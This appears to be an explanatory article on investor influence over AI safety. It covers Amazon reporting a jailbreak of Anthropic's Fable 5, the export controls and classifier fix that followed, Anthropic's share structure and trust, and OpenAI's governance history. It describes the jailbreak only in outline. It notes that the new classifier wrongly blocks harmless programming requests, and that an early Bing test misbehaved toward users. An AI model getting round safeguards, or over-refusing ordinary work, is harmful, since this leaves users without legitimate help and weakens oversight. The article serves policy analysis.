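To learn whether the jailbreak exposes abilities that weaker models lack, testers would have to use it on difficult code and compare Fable 5's answers with those models' answers. Anthropic says that the reported technique did not expose any of the abilities unique to Mythos, but its post gives detailed results only for the examples in Amazon's paper. Officials said they had run their own tests but did not publish them. The available evidence therefore favours Anthropic's view that the reported behaviour was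 minor, though there is some uncertainty about what else the technique could do.

Some officials had other reasons to act. The administration had threatened Anthropic with export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign company with alleged ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. Anthropic says it revoked that access without needing the threat. According to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite, the National Security Agency, which handles electronic intelligence, was pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out.

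Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* offered a further explanation. Its unnamed sources said the government suspected that a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak, Nolan reports, though Semafor could not establish what evidence the government had. Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access to Mythos with it. The company was also in a legal dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models. Amazon's report probably prompted the order, but the officials who received it already distrusted Anthropic, and some already wanted controls.

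### What Anthropic changed

Senior technical staff from Anthropic reached Washington by Sunday 14 June, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. Officials were reportedly demanding safeguards that nobody could bypass, which Anthropic and many outside experts considered impossible. The two sides eventually settled for something much narrower.

Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise and block the behaviour described in Amazon's paper, and says it stops the specific technique in more than 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, Anthropic tells the user and sends the request to the less capable Opus 4.8. Gulf News' *Claude Fable 5 is back after US ban* reports that the underlying model did not fundamentally change. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* describes the fix as a single filter aimed at one technique.

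Anthropic arrived with some changes already in place. According to the US official who spoke to Axios, the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's office for testing AI models, judged these changes inadequate and asked for more. Anthropic doesn't mention a rejection in its own account. It says CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. CAISI could have thought the safeguards were strong overall and still wanted a better fix for this flaw.

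The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services the next day, about 18 and a half days after switching it off. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes a post in which Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Before the order, US law did not require such approval for a new model.

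Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. If a programmer makes 1,000 harmless requests a week and the classifier wrongly blocks five more of them, a weaker model would answer those five. Across millions of users, this would affect a lot of legitimate work. Anthropic has not published the real rate, so nobody outside the company can weigh the wrongly blocked requests against the classifier's benefit.

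Moussouris had predicted that Anthropic could not meaningfully fix the behaviour without making the model worse at defence. The 99% figure suggests that Anthropic could block this particular technique, but the extra false alarms support her warning that defence would suffer. The fix evidently did not change her mind, since she titled a later post *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*.

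Anthropic also agreed to give government officials earlier access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It will tell officials about significant jailbreaks, share the new safeguards for testing, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. These promises could affect many later models, whereas the classifier addressed one technique in one model.

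The dispute also exposed the lack of any agreed measure of how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic's main rival, OpenAI, was not in the initial group. The draft scores a jailbreak on four things:

- how much it adds to what an attacker can already do with other tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
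- how little work an attacker needs to turn it into a real attack
- how easily other people can find or obtain it

On Anthropic's evidence, the Fable 5 jailbreak would score low on the first criterion and probably low on the second. The researchers needed several manual steps to produce their scripts, which suggests a low or medium score on the third. The jailbreak's wording was simple and the press soon published it, so it would score high on the fourth. Under such a system, Anthropic would probably have fixed the flaw routinely, without taking the model offline. Amazon might have scored the first criterion differently, but the companies would then have known which test to run next.

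### Did Amazon's stake matter?

Amazon acted most clearly as a security researcher. Its staff tested Fable 5, wrote up what they found and sent it to the developer, which any capable customer could have done once the model was on sale. In its public statement, Amazon presented itself as a cloud provider that advises governments. As a cloud provider, it also had a direct reason for concern, because it was selling the model to its customers and might have to answer for an attack that used it.

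There is much less evidence that Amazon acted as a shareholder. It had no votes at Anthropic, and the registration statement shows that it had no board seat, although Tech Times' *Amazon Triggered Claude Fable 5 Shutdown* (2026) and the newsletter Resilient Cyber both said it had one. No published account describes Amazon threatening to sell its stake, withhold an investment or use any other right it had as an investor.

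As a shareholder, Amazon also had a financial reason to keep the problem private. Anthropic had just raised money at a valuation of $965 billion and had filed to list its shares. A government order against its best product could have spoiled the listing. Jassy may not have expected such a drastic response, though Herrera and Nolan think he almost certainly knew about the tension between Anthropic and the administration.

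Some commentators suspected Amazon of seeking a competitive advantage. aicentral's *Investor and Informant* points out that the order did not affect the competing models Amazon sells through Bedrock. But it did not affect Anthropic's older models either, so customers who lost Fable 5 could switch to Claude Opus 4.8 instead of one of Amazon's own models. Amazon also lost a new product it had been promoting for three days. Jassy's reported warning covered every developer's models, which fits poorly with a plan to damage one developer. A commercial motive remains possible, but no published evidence directly supports it.

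Even if Amazon had owned no part of Anthropic, Amazon's researchers could still have tested Fable 5 through the public service, and Jassy could still have reached the White House as head of one of the government's main technology suppliers. At least five other companies reportedly reached senior officials too. The power to remove the model everywhere came from the Commerce Department, not from Amazon's shares.

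Amazon's stake in Anthropic may still have made the warning more persuasive. Officials would have wondered whether a pure competitor was complaining to hurt a rival. They had a reason to believe Amazon, because it had billions of dollars in Anthropic and would lose money by exaggerating a flaw. Sacks emphasised that the warning came from a trusted partner of both sides. The investment had also helped to build the close technical relationship between the companies, and without it Amazon might have been a less familiar partner. The outcome would probably have been similar without the shares, although officials might have taken longer to act.

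### Was there time for a private fix?

Fable 5 had been public for only two days when Jassy spoke to Bessent. If the researchers began their tests after the release, as Herrera and Nolan's account suggests, Anthropic had at most about two days to reproduce the flaw, decide how much it mattered and repair it. The fix that the government accepted took more than two weeks, with engineers working on little else and officials checking the results. We can therefore learn little from this case about whether private reports from investors work, because Anthropic never had a realistic chance to act on this one.

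Even with more time, Anthropic might not have hurried to fix the flaw, because it regarded the behaviour as a borderline case inside its safety margin and a stricter classifier would annoy paying customers. If Jassy had kept the matter private, Anthropic's safety team might reasonably have worked on more dangerous jailbreaks first. Amazon could then have threatened to stop offering Fable 5 on Bedrock, but no account mentions Amazon making such a threat or restricting the model before the government's order.

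By going to the government, Amazon got a fix it might not have obtained alone, but it did not control the other consequences. The order also took Mythos 5 away from companies that were using it to find flaws in their own software. Amazon's customers lost Fable 5 too, and when it returned on 1 July, they had to wait while Anthropic restored access on the cloud services separately. One Amazon engineer told Herrera and Nolan that some colleagues joked that the company had "snitched", while others regretted never getting to try the model.

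Anthropic might also have won if it had challenged the order in court. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground" because Congress had not written export laws with public AI services in mind. But Lutnick had warned of criminal and civil penalties, and a court case could have kept the models offline longer than the repair did.

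### Amazon and Anthropic after June

The two companies kept working together. Amazon stepped back from the negotiations in Washington after reporting the flaw, but it helped Anthropic and the government review the evidence and joined the work on scoring jailbreaks. Anthropic thanked its industry partners when the models returned and did not publicly criticise Amazon for going to the government. Anthropic's value more than doubled between the May funding round and its stock market debut in November, so the shutdown did no obvious lasting harm to Amazon's investment.

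Anthropic warned new investors in its prospectus that something similar could happen again. It listed the June restrictions among the government actions that had disrupted its business, and said its reputation with customers, partners and investors could suffer (Business Standard, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*, 2026). Anyone who buys Anthropic's shares therefore takes on the risk that a report about one jailbreak, from Amazon or anyone else, will lead the government to stop sales of a model.

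Amazon gained a larger role in supervising the next model. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026, it put the model in a special category with extra rules on data retention, safety review and access. When customers use the model on Amazon's cloud, Amazon may keep their prompts and the model's answers for up to 30 days, and its staff may review them for safety, IT Brief Australia reports. Those reviewers could notice a customer repeatedly trying to get around the safeguards, and so find a jailbreak without having to invent it in a test.

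That arrangement also dealt with a commercial problem. In June, Securosis had complained that AWS was giving up Bedrock's promise to keep customers' data away from the companies that make the models. Under the newer arrangement, Amazon can do the safety review itself. AWS (2026) also announced a system, built with Anthropic, that will let eligible customers use such models while keeping their data in a cloud environment they control. A bank could then use Fable 5.1 on confidential records with less worry about who might read them.

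Later that month Amazon made its first notable contribution to the public debate over whether AI companies should slow down. It called for rigorous testing and said developers should release models only when they are ready and safe, according to a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, *Amazon Enters AI Safety Fray, Calls For "Rigorous Testing," Safeguards* (2026). Amazon did not ask for a slowdown, and a spokesperson said, "We don't see it as a choice between progress and safety."

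Amazon had commercial reasons to take that position. A slowdown could reduce demand for its data centres and the value of its stake in Anthropic, while better testing would protect both from another sudden recall. Amazon also warned of "risks if that doesn't happen collectively". A developer that tests for an extra month on its own may lose customers to one that doesn't. Amazon has invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it would risk less under a standard that applied to both.

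## Why do Amazon and Google have no vote at Anthropic?

Amazon and Google have no vote at Anthropic because they accepted non-voting stock. This probably suited everyone involved, since Anthropic's founders wanted to keep control of the company and the two cloud companies had reasons to avoid a holding that competition authorities might treat as control. The companies have not published their negotiations, so it is hard to know which reason mattered more.

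Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, compares the two companies' arrangement with Anthropic to Microsoft's 1997 rescue of its competitor Apple, in which Microsoft invested $150 million in return for non-voting stock.

Besides withholding votes from its partners, Anthropic gave its founders extra votes for the first time when it listed on 19 November. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* had reported that the plan was partly meant to protect the founders from outside shareholders.

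### Five classes of stock

Anthropic has five classes of common stock. Class A and Class N carry a claim on the company's value, and the other three exist only to allocate votes.

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on | When it changes or ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other ordinary shareholders | One vote per share on general matters | No set end |
| N | Mainly strategic investors | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Becomes Class A when the holder sells to an unaffiliated buyer |
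| F | Founder LLC, a company whose members are the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the vote on general matters | Ends some time after most founders have left |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing a majority of the directors | Has its own conditions for amendment |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | Ends when Class F ends |

Founder LLC owns a single Class F share. According to Libnanews, this share carries 50.1% of the total votes on the day of the vote, whereas most shares carry a fixed number of votes. If Anthropic issues a billion new Class A shares, the Class F share gains about a billion votes.

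Each of the seven founders has one vote inside Founder LLC, and a majority normally decides how to use the Class F share. Any four founders can therefore control most shareholder votes, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, cannot do so alone. Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, is not a member and has no part in the decision.

The Class F share carries a vote in electing three of the seven directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust alone elects the other four.

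Class N shareholders can vote as a class on only one matter. Under Delaware law, Anthropic needs their approval before it amends its charter in a way that harms the class's rights. Asianet Newsable reports that Amazon held 33.9% of Class N and Google 31.6% in the 17 November filing, so together they could block such a change. They could use this vote to protect their right to convert or sell their shares, but not to demand a safer model.

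### How a 12% cap fits a larger holding

Lichtenberg reports that the final prospectus lowered Amazon's stake from 14.7% to 14.6% and Google's from 13.7% to 13.4% after Anthropic set its share price at $83. Google was spending about $10 billion on new shares at the listing price, which buys about 120 million shares at $83, compared with 135 million at the $74 Anthropic had assumed earlier.

Amazon also has convertible notes that it has not exchanged for shares. Converting all of them would have raised its stake to 23.8% on the earlier figures, or 23.6% on the final ones. The notes represent about 1.5 billion more shares, worth roughly $128 billion at the listing price.

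Amazon holds a 14.6% stake despite an ownership cap of 12%, partly because the cap limits the conversion of notes into shares. Amazon can convert notes only while its stake is at or below 12%, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that it must sell shares it already owns.

The two percentages may also be based on different counts of Anthropic's shares. The 14.6% is Amazon's 1.94 billion shares divided by the roughly 13.3 billion that exist. A diluted count also includes shares the company may have to issue later, for example to employees with stock options. Clubic's *Google et Amazon vont détenir près d'un tiers d'Anthropic* gives a diluted valuation of $1,405 billion at $78 a share, which implies about 18 billion shares. Amazon would own less than 11% of those, well below the cap. The contract would show which count applies.

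Amazon could have waived the cap for the listing but chose not to. It gave up very little by waiting to convert its notes. They rise in value with the shares because Amazon can convert them at only a few dollars a share, and as a lender it would be paid before shareholders if Anthropic failed. Extra Class N shares would also have given Amazon no extra votes.

Google's cap is 14.99%, according to Infobae, and its stake is still below that. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026), if Google's purchase at the listing had taken it over a contractual limit, it would have received fewer shares and lent Anthropic the rest of the money through another note. Caps of this kind let a strategic investor keep investing after it has reached the largest shareholding it wants.

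For now, Amazon can't easily sell its shares either. According to Protos' *Amazon cash burn accelerates as it waits to sell Anthropic shares*, Amazon agreed with the banks that ran the listing not to sell any shares for 27 days. After that it could sell only 1.8%, and some restrictions last for up to a year. So for much of Anthropic's first year as a listed company, Amazon can't vote against the management or threaten to sell a large part of its stake.

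### A vote that every outside shareholder supports

Judging from Amazon's and Google's stakes, Anthropic has about 7.4 billion Class A shares and 5.7 billion Class N shares. According to figures in Financial Express, the founders hold about 1.7 billion of the Class A shares, or about 13% of all shares. This is higher than the 10% that Reuters calculated, partly because it includes some stock options and other shares the founders do not yet own.

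Class A shares together have 49.9% of the vote. If every outside holder supports the proposal and the founders oppose it, the supporters have 5.7 billion of the 7.4 billion Class A votes, or about 38% of the total vote. The founders have the other 62%, counting their own shares and Class F.

Now suppose that Anthropic also gives every Class N share a vote, and that Amazon, Google and the other Class N holders all support the proposal. This brings the ordinary votes to 13.1 billion, so the Class F share's votes increase from about 7.4 billion to about 13.1 billion. The supporters still lose, and Amazon gains only about 7% of the total vote.

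| Who supports the proposal | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Every Class A holder except the founders | 38% | 62% |
| Every Class A holder, including the founders with their own shares | 49.9% | 50.1% |
| Every Class A holder except the founders, and every Class N holder with a new vote | 43% | 57% |

The outcome in the middle row could arise because the rules do not require the founders to vote their own shares the same way as Class F. Four founders might direct the Class F vote against a proposal that all the other shareholders support.

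Outside shareholders could still win if the founders were divided. When Founder LLC has no majority, its vote generally splits in the same proportions as the Class A vote, provided enough members take part. Suppose three founders support the jailbreak test, three oppose it and one abstains. If 60% of the Class A votes are in favour, so are 60% of the Class F votes, and the proposal passes. A large pension fund could then decide the result, but Amazon could not, because its shares are in Class N.

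Winning a vote for directors would also achieve less than at most companies. Even if outside shareholders filled all three seats open to them, the directors elected by the trust would outnumber theirs four to three.

### When the founders' control ends

The founders' control begins to end only when fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days. After another 450 days, Anthropic takes back the Class F share without paying for it. This process takes about 18 months from the departure that triggers it, though dissolving Founder LLC could end the arrangement sooner.

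Class A shareholders would then control general votes, but they could not replace the board quickly. Anthropic would divide its directors into three groups of similar size with three-year terms, according to a Reuters report on KSL. Most large American companies have switched this century to electing every director each year, which makes boards more responsive to shareholders.

If Anthropic's founders retired, the trust would keep its power to elect a majority of the board. Amazon and Google would still have no vote while they owned Class N shares, unless Anthropic changed the terms of those shares.

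### The part competition law plays

Competition authorities review mergers to stop companies from gaining too much power over a market. Buying part of a competitor can also lead to a review. In the United Kingdom, it is enough to acquire "material influence", the ability to affect another company's policy in a way that matters to how it competes.

Material influence is the lowest of three levels of control in British merger law. The next is de facto control, where one company in practice decides the other's policy, and the highest is a controlling interest, which usually means more than half of the votes. Moving up a level can also count as a merger.

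The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which applies these rules, usually presumes that an investor with more than 25% of the votes has material influence, because that share is enough to block major decisions that need a 75% majority. The CMA may examine holdings of 15% or more, and sometimes smaller ones. It also considers board seats, technical expertise, loans and supply contracts, so an investor with no votes can still have material influence.

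Google's 14.99% cap is just below the 15% threshold. Delaware's takeover rules also use 15%, though, and both thresholds mainly concern voting shares. The cap looks like a legal precaution, but no published account explains which rule it was meant to avoid.

The CMA reached three different results when it examined the main AI partnerships:

- In September 2024, it found that Amazon's partnership with Anthropic was outside its powers. Anthropic had less than £70 million of revenue in the United Kingdom, and the two companies' combined market share was too small. The CMA therefore did not need to decide whether Amazon had material influence.
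- In November 2024, it found that Google had not acquired material influence over Anthropic.
- In March 2025, it found that Microsoft had acquired material influence over OpenAI in 2019 but had not moved up to de facto control. Microsoft had recently loosened its hold on OpenAI's supply of computing power, which counted against a finding of control.

The CMA found only that the Microsoft partnership involved no new merger for it to review, and it stressed that this did not rule out competition concerns. The case also shows that an investor can gain material influence without the right to elect a board, mainly by being an indispensable supplier.

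Amazon could not rely on Anthropic's British revenue being too low for a review today. The threshold has since risen to £100 million, but Anthropic earned $33.24 billion worldwide in the first nine months of 2026. Even 1% of that would be about $330 million, which is above the threshold. If Amazon now obtained votes or a board seat, the CMA would probably have to consider whether it had gained material influence over Anthropic.

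American law creates a similar incentive. Companies must notify the government before large purchases of voting shares, while non-voting shares are generally exempt. A non-voting stake can still be challenged in court. In November 2024, as part of a case about internet search, the Justice Department asked a court to make Google sell its investments in AI companies. It dropped that request in March 2025. Court documents from that month showed that Google owned 14% of Anthropic, Clubic reports.

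Removing the votes has not satisfied every critic, because some concerns about the partnerships don't depend on votes. Lina Khan, who opened the Federal Trade Commission's inquiry into AI partnerships when she led the agency, told Axios in the week of the listing that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators. Anthropic also warned investors that its partners could learn about its operations and use that knowledge to compete with it.

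### A safety veto in the hands of a competitor

If Amazon had negotiated a right to stop Anthropic from releasing any model that failed a safety test, it could have used that right in June 2026 to hold back Fable 5 while Anthropic repaired the flaw, without involving the government. But it could also have delayed Fable 5 until one of its own Nova models was ready, and said it was worried about jailbreaks.

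A competition authority would have trouble telling these motives apart, and Amazon might have both. The power to decide when a competitor releases its main product is among the main concerns of merger control. So the rules that discourage Amazon from controlling Anthropic also discourage it from acquiring a strong means of demanding safety.

Competition law still allows investors to ask for safety. A finding of material influence lets the CMA review a deal, which it can then approve. Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI for years without having to give it up. But the law makes a veto harder and less certain to obtain, and an investor that mainly wants cloud sales and a rising share price may decide it isn't worth the trouble.

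Investors could also ask for rights that are less useful for harming a competitor. For example, Amazon might ask Anthropic to give an independent laboratory time to test each model and report the results to Anthropic's board. Amazon would have little chance to abuse this arrangement because it would not run the test or decide the release date. It would also have less control over the outcome, since the board could release a model despite a bad result.

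The case against giving Amazon a vote is stronger than its June report alone might suggest. Amazon's interest in safety happened to be useful then, but it will always have a competitor's interests as well. If someone outside management should be able to stop a release, a better choice would be a body with no competing product and no money in the company, which Anthropic says it has.

### Can the trust do what investors cannot?

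The Long-Term Benefit Trust is supposed to have five trustees, with experience in fields such as AI safety, national security and public policy. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health, chairs the trust. The trustees choose their own successors. Amazon and Google have no say in who becomes a trustee, and neither do the founders through their Class F share.

The trust works only through the directors. According to NDTV Profit, it can't dismiss the chief executive under the powers in the prospectus, and it does not set the company's strategy. In 2023, when the trust elected one of five directors, an Anthropic spokesperson gave the same account in TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*.

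If an investor told the trustees that Anthropic was ignoring a dangerous flaw, the trustees could ask the directors they had elected to look into it. If those directors refused, the trustees could replace them with people who would order a fix or, in an extreme case, dismiss the chief executive. This might work against a management that neglected safety for months, but it would be far too slow for a dispute like the one over Fable 5.

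An investor would probably do better to write directly to the board's committee on safety and risk. At the time of the listing, its members, both elected by the trust, were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

The trust can also lose its board majority by leaving a seat empty. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reported that one of the trust's four seats was vacant in early October, which left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive could break a tie, so Dario Amodei would have decided if the six directors had split evenly over whether to withdraw a model. Anthropic was expected to amend that charter before the listing.

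Zvi Mowshowitz, who read the listing documents for his newsletter thezvi, thinks the trust looks well suited to corporate governance but not to AI safety. Its choice of directors partly supports his view. It elected Narasimhan, Liddell and Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, none of whom made a career in AI safety. But Narasimhan knows an industry in which companies must test products for years before selling them, and that experience may be more useful on a board than skill at finding jailbreaks.

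### Who can overrule the trust?

Critics used to worry that investors could abolish the trust. Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, but it did not publish the percentage required. Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows the safety policies of AI companies, argued in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024) that outsiders could not rely on the trust until they knew how easily shareholders could override it.

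In Anthropic's charter, loops found no way for shareholders to override the trust. The charter required the trust's own consent, as well as a supermajority of several classes of stock, to convert the trust's share into ordinary stock. But the trust also has a separate agreement, which was not public in October, and loops presumed that it allowed a large majority of shareholders to dissolve the trust.

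The listing documents make an investor revolt much less likely. Amazon and Google, the two largest outside shareholders, have no general vote. The other outside shareholders cannot form a majority without the founders, so they could hardly form a supermajority if Class F counted in the vote.

The founders have much more power than Amazon and Google. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. Employees have Class E votes on certain special matters, and he says they receive these almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. An engineer who pledges half of her shares can therefore still vote on matters that affect the company's basic structure.

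The founders might need employees' votes to change the trust. Suppose, for simplicity, that a change required two-thirds of all votes and that shares counted as they do in an ordinary vote. The founders would have about 62%, so they would need only another 5% from employees. Outside shareholders would have at most 38% and could not change the trust even if they all agreed. The real threshold and the weight of the Class E votes may be different, but Mowshowitz's conclusion is similar.

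If he is right, the trust protects Anthropic's safety policy better against investors than against the people who run the company. Shareholders who wanted faster releases could not remove the trust. But the founders and employees also own a lot of stock, and they might come to see a cautious board as an obstacle. The trustees could hold out against a chief executive with little staff support, and would find it much harder if most of the company agreed with him.

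Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that the trust's share passes to someone who does not support the company's mission. The directors would still have to respect the company's public benefit purpose, according to the Reuters report on KSL. This duty is a weaker protection than the trust because it lets directors balance safety against profit.

The founders might use their control to make Anthropic safer. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* quotes a warning in the filing that the structure could lead to decisions that "may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests". Founders with 50.1% of the vote can delay a profitable model without fearing that shareholders will replace them, but they can also ignore a shareholder who asks for a delay.

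## How much say have investors had over safety at OpenAI?

Investors have had more say over who runs OpenAI than over how safe its models are. At different times its funders have held a board seat, helped review new models before release, and observed board meetings. There is little public evidence that any of these arrangements led to a particular safety fix. Microsoft's influence was clearest in November 2023, when it had no board seat but helped bring back the chief executive the board had just dismissed.

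OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity, which has no shareholders, so its first funders were donors. In 2019 it created a for-profit company, controlled by the charity's board, that could take investors' money. Investors could earn a return up to a fixed limit but could not choose the directors.

### A grant that came with a board seat

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017), a foundation that helps the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, give away their fortune, recommended granting OpenAI $30 million over three years. The foundation's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board, where he and one other director would oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work.

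OpenAI had asked about funding for safety research, and the foundation replied with this broader proposal. The foundation expected the partnership to do more good than the research it funded. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to argue for more work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. He also wanted OpenAI to study the policy problems that advanced AI might cause.

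The grant gave the foundation no shares, so Karnofsky had no investment to protect if he argued for delaying a model. But he had close personal ties to the people he would oversee. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised the foundation and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The foundation disclosed these ties when it announced the grant.

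Open Philanthropy also planned to ask whether the partnership had produced "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities" or changed its own thinking. The public has never had a full answer. In *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Karnofsky said that taking part in OpenAI's early decisions had been important and had brought benefits, but he did not name a decision he had changed.

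OpenAI made some cautious choices while Karnofsky was a director. In 2019, for example, it held back the largest version of its language model GPT-2 for several months because it feared misuse. Karnofsky may have encouraged that caution, or OpenAI's staff may have chosen it without him. The seat certainly gave the foundation access, but its influence is harder to judge. Board discussions are usually confidential, and even someone who attended them would find it hard to say what the company would have done with a different director.

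Some critics think the grant did harm by helping OpenAI advance AI faster, which left less time to prepare for the risks. Karnofsky agreed in Patel's interview that faster progress is bad, all else being equal, but did not accept that OpenAI had been a negative force overall. The critics' argument applies to anyone who invests in a developer to make it safer. The money buys influence but also pays for more powerful models, so the influence has to improve safety enough to make up for the faster progress.

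Karnofsky left the board in 2021. He had a conflict of interest after Daniela Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI to start Anthropic. Helen Toner, a policy researcher who had once worked at Open Philanthropy but did not represent it, became a director the same year. She was one of the four directors who later voted to dismiss OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

### Microsoft's money and the joint safety board

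Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, according to Quartz (2026). The first investment was 33 times Open Philanthropy's total grant. Yet Microsoft did not get its own board seat, though one person served on both companies' boards for a time.

The investment made Microsoft dependent on OpenAI as well. In a 2022 email used as evidence in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the two companies, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he did not want Microsoft to become IBM and OpenAI the next Microsoft, GeekWire reports. He was referring to IBM's early reliance on Microsoft for personal computer software. He also called the decision to invest a "one-way door", meaning one that Microsoft could not easily reverse. Like Amazon at Anthropic, Microsoft could not easily threaten to leave over a safety flaw.

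Microsoft gained a direct part in safety decisions through the Deployment Safety Board, a joint committee with OpenAI. Microsoft says the two companies set up the board's review process in 2021, before any law required one. They agreed on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger a review. When a model crossed one, the board had to review it before its first release or before either company built it into another product. The review included testing what the model could do. The board reviewed several models, including GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023.

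This is the closest any large investor in OpenAI is publicly known to have come to a regular say over releases. An ordinary director might hear about a model once, in a summary from management, whereas the committee could look at test results for each one. If its reviewers had found that a new model would explain how to break into a hospital's computers, they could have asked for more safety training before either company sold it, and Microsoft's engineers could have helped check the result.

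But Microsoft also wanted to use the models in its own products, so a delay would have cost it money too. The two companies usually wanted the same thing on release dates, so neither had much reason to insist on waiting. This made their joint committee a weaker check than it would have been if their interests had differed. Little is public about who sat on the committee, what happened when its members disagreed, or whether it ever turned a model down.

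Daniel Kokotajlo researched governance at OpenAI from 2022 to 2024. He said in a New York Times report carried by the NZ Herald that the company's safety procedures, including the committee, rarely seemed to slow anything down.

### The test in India

Kokotajlo's main example was Microsoft's quiet test of a new version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022. Some OpenAI employees believed that this version contained GPT-4, then unreleased. Kokotajlo said he was told that Microsoft had not obtained the committee's approval. He said the committee learned of the test through reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing it more widely.

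A Microsoft spokesperson denied the claim when it appeared in June 2024. He told the New York Times that the tests in India had not used any OpenAI model, and that a predecessor of the committee had approved Microsoft's first product based on GPT-4 in early 2023.

Later testimony supports Kokotajlo. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI until the end of 2024, testified in Musk's lawsuit in 2026. According to Courthouse News, she said the companies had launched test versions in India without initial safety or board approval, and cited this as an example of OpenAI failing to follow its own procedures. She called the product a version of ChatGPT, while Kokotajlo called it Bing, but they were probably describing the same episode.

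Neither witness is neutral. Kokotajlo was repeating what others had told him, and had left OpenAI because he no longer trusted it to behave responsibly. Campbell's evidence helped Musk, who argued that OpenAI had abandoned its mission. Still, two former employees with different jobs gave similar accounts, one of them under oath, so some test in India probably began before the required review.

If Microsoft started testing Bing before the safety committee had met, it weakened the safety procedure. It seems to have put improving its search engine ahead of a careful review. Microsoft later limited how long people could talk to the public version of Bing, but by then the strange behaviour had become news around the world. Giving an investor a place on a safety committee will not help much if the investor can start testing a product before the committee has met.

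### The firing and return of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. Microsoft, which had by then committed $13 billion to the company, learned of the decision only at the last moment. According to People Matters, Nadella testified in 2026 that he was "pretty surprised" and immediately asked the directors for an explanation.

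Nadella did not get an explanation that satisfied him. California Insider reports that board members cited a "consistent pattern of lying" and concerns about safety procedures. Nadella suspected jealousy or poor communication instead, and told the court that the board's handling of the matter was "amateur city".

The next day Microsoft's lawyers drew up the papers for a new company that could employ OpenAI's staff. Nadella said he feared the staff would leave in large numbers, and did not want other companies to hire them. On Monday he announced that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, would join Microsoft. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned.

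Microsoft's threat to hire OpenAI's staff was much easier to believe than a threat to stop supplying computing power. Suppose that OpenAI's work was worth $100 billion to Microsoft and that most of this value came from its staff. Microsoft might keep $80 billion of that value if it hired them together, but only $30 billion if they scattered to other companies. Hiring them would then leave Microsoft $50 billion better off, so the directors had good reason to take the threat seriously.

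Microsoft also influenced who joined the new board. On 21 November, while negotiating his return, Altman texted Microsoft executives about possible directors, and they favoured some candidates and opposed others. Musk's lawyers argued that these messages showed how much influence Microsoft had without any formal role. Nadella replied that Altman had started the discussion and that the board could have ignored his suggestions, according to GeekWire.

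Both may be right. The directors had no legal duty to listen to Microsoft, but if they refused to compromise, they could have been left in charge of a company with hardly any staff. Employees had threatened to leave, and Microsoft made that practical by offering them jobs.

Altman returned within a week. Courthouse News reports that three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him resigned. The fourth, Adam D'Angelo, stayed, and the software executive Bret Taylor joined the board as chair, along with the former Treasury Secretary Larry Summers.

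Musk's lawyers used video testimony from Tasha McCauley, one of the directors who left, to argue that Altman had made it impossible for the board to do its job and that his return weakened it further. On this view, a charity's board should be able to dismiss a chief executive it does not trust, and Microsoft helped show that OpenAI's board could not. Nadella's supporters could answer that the directors nearly destroyed the company without explaining why, and that its collapse would have done nothing for safety. Which side is right depends largely on how serious the directors' safety concerns were, and they said very little about them at the time.

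Nadella's stated aims were to keep the staff together and protect the partnership, and he did not have to decide whether OpenAI's safety procedures were good enough before he acted. The episode shows that an investor without a board seat can help undo a board's decision if most of the employees also oppose it.

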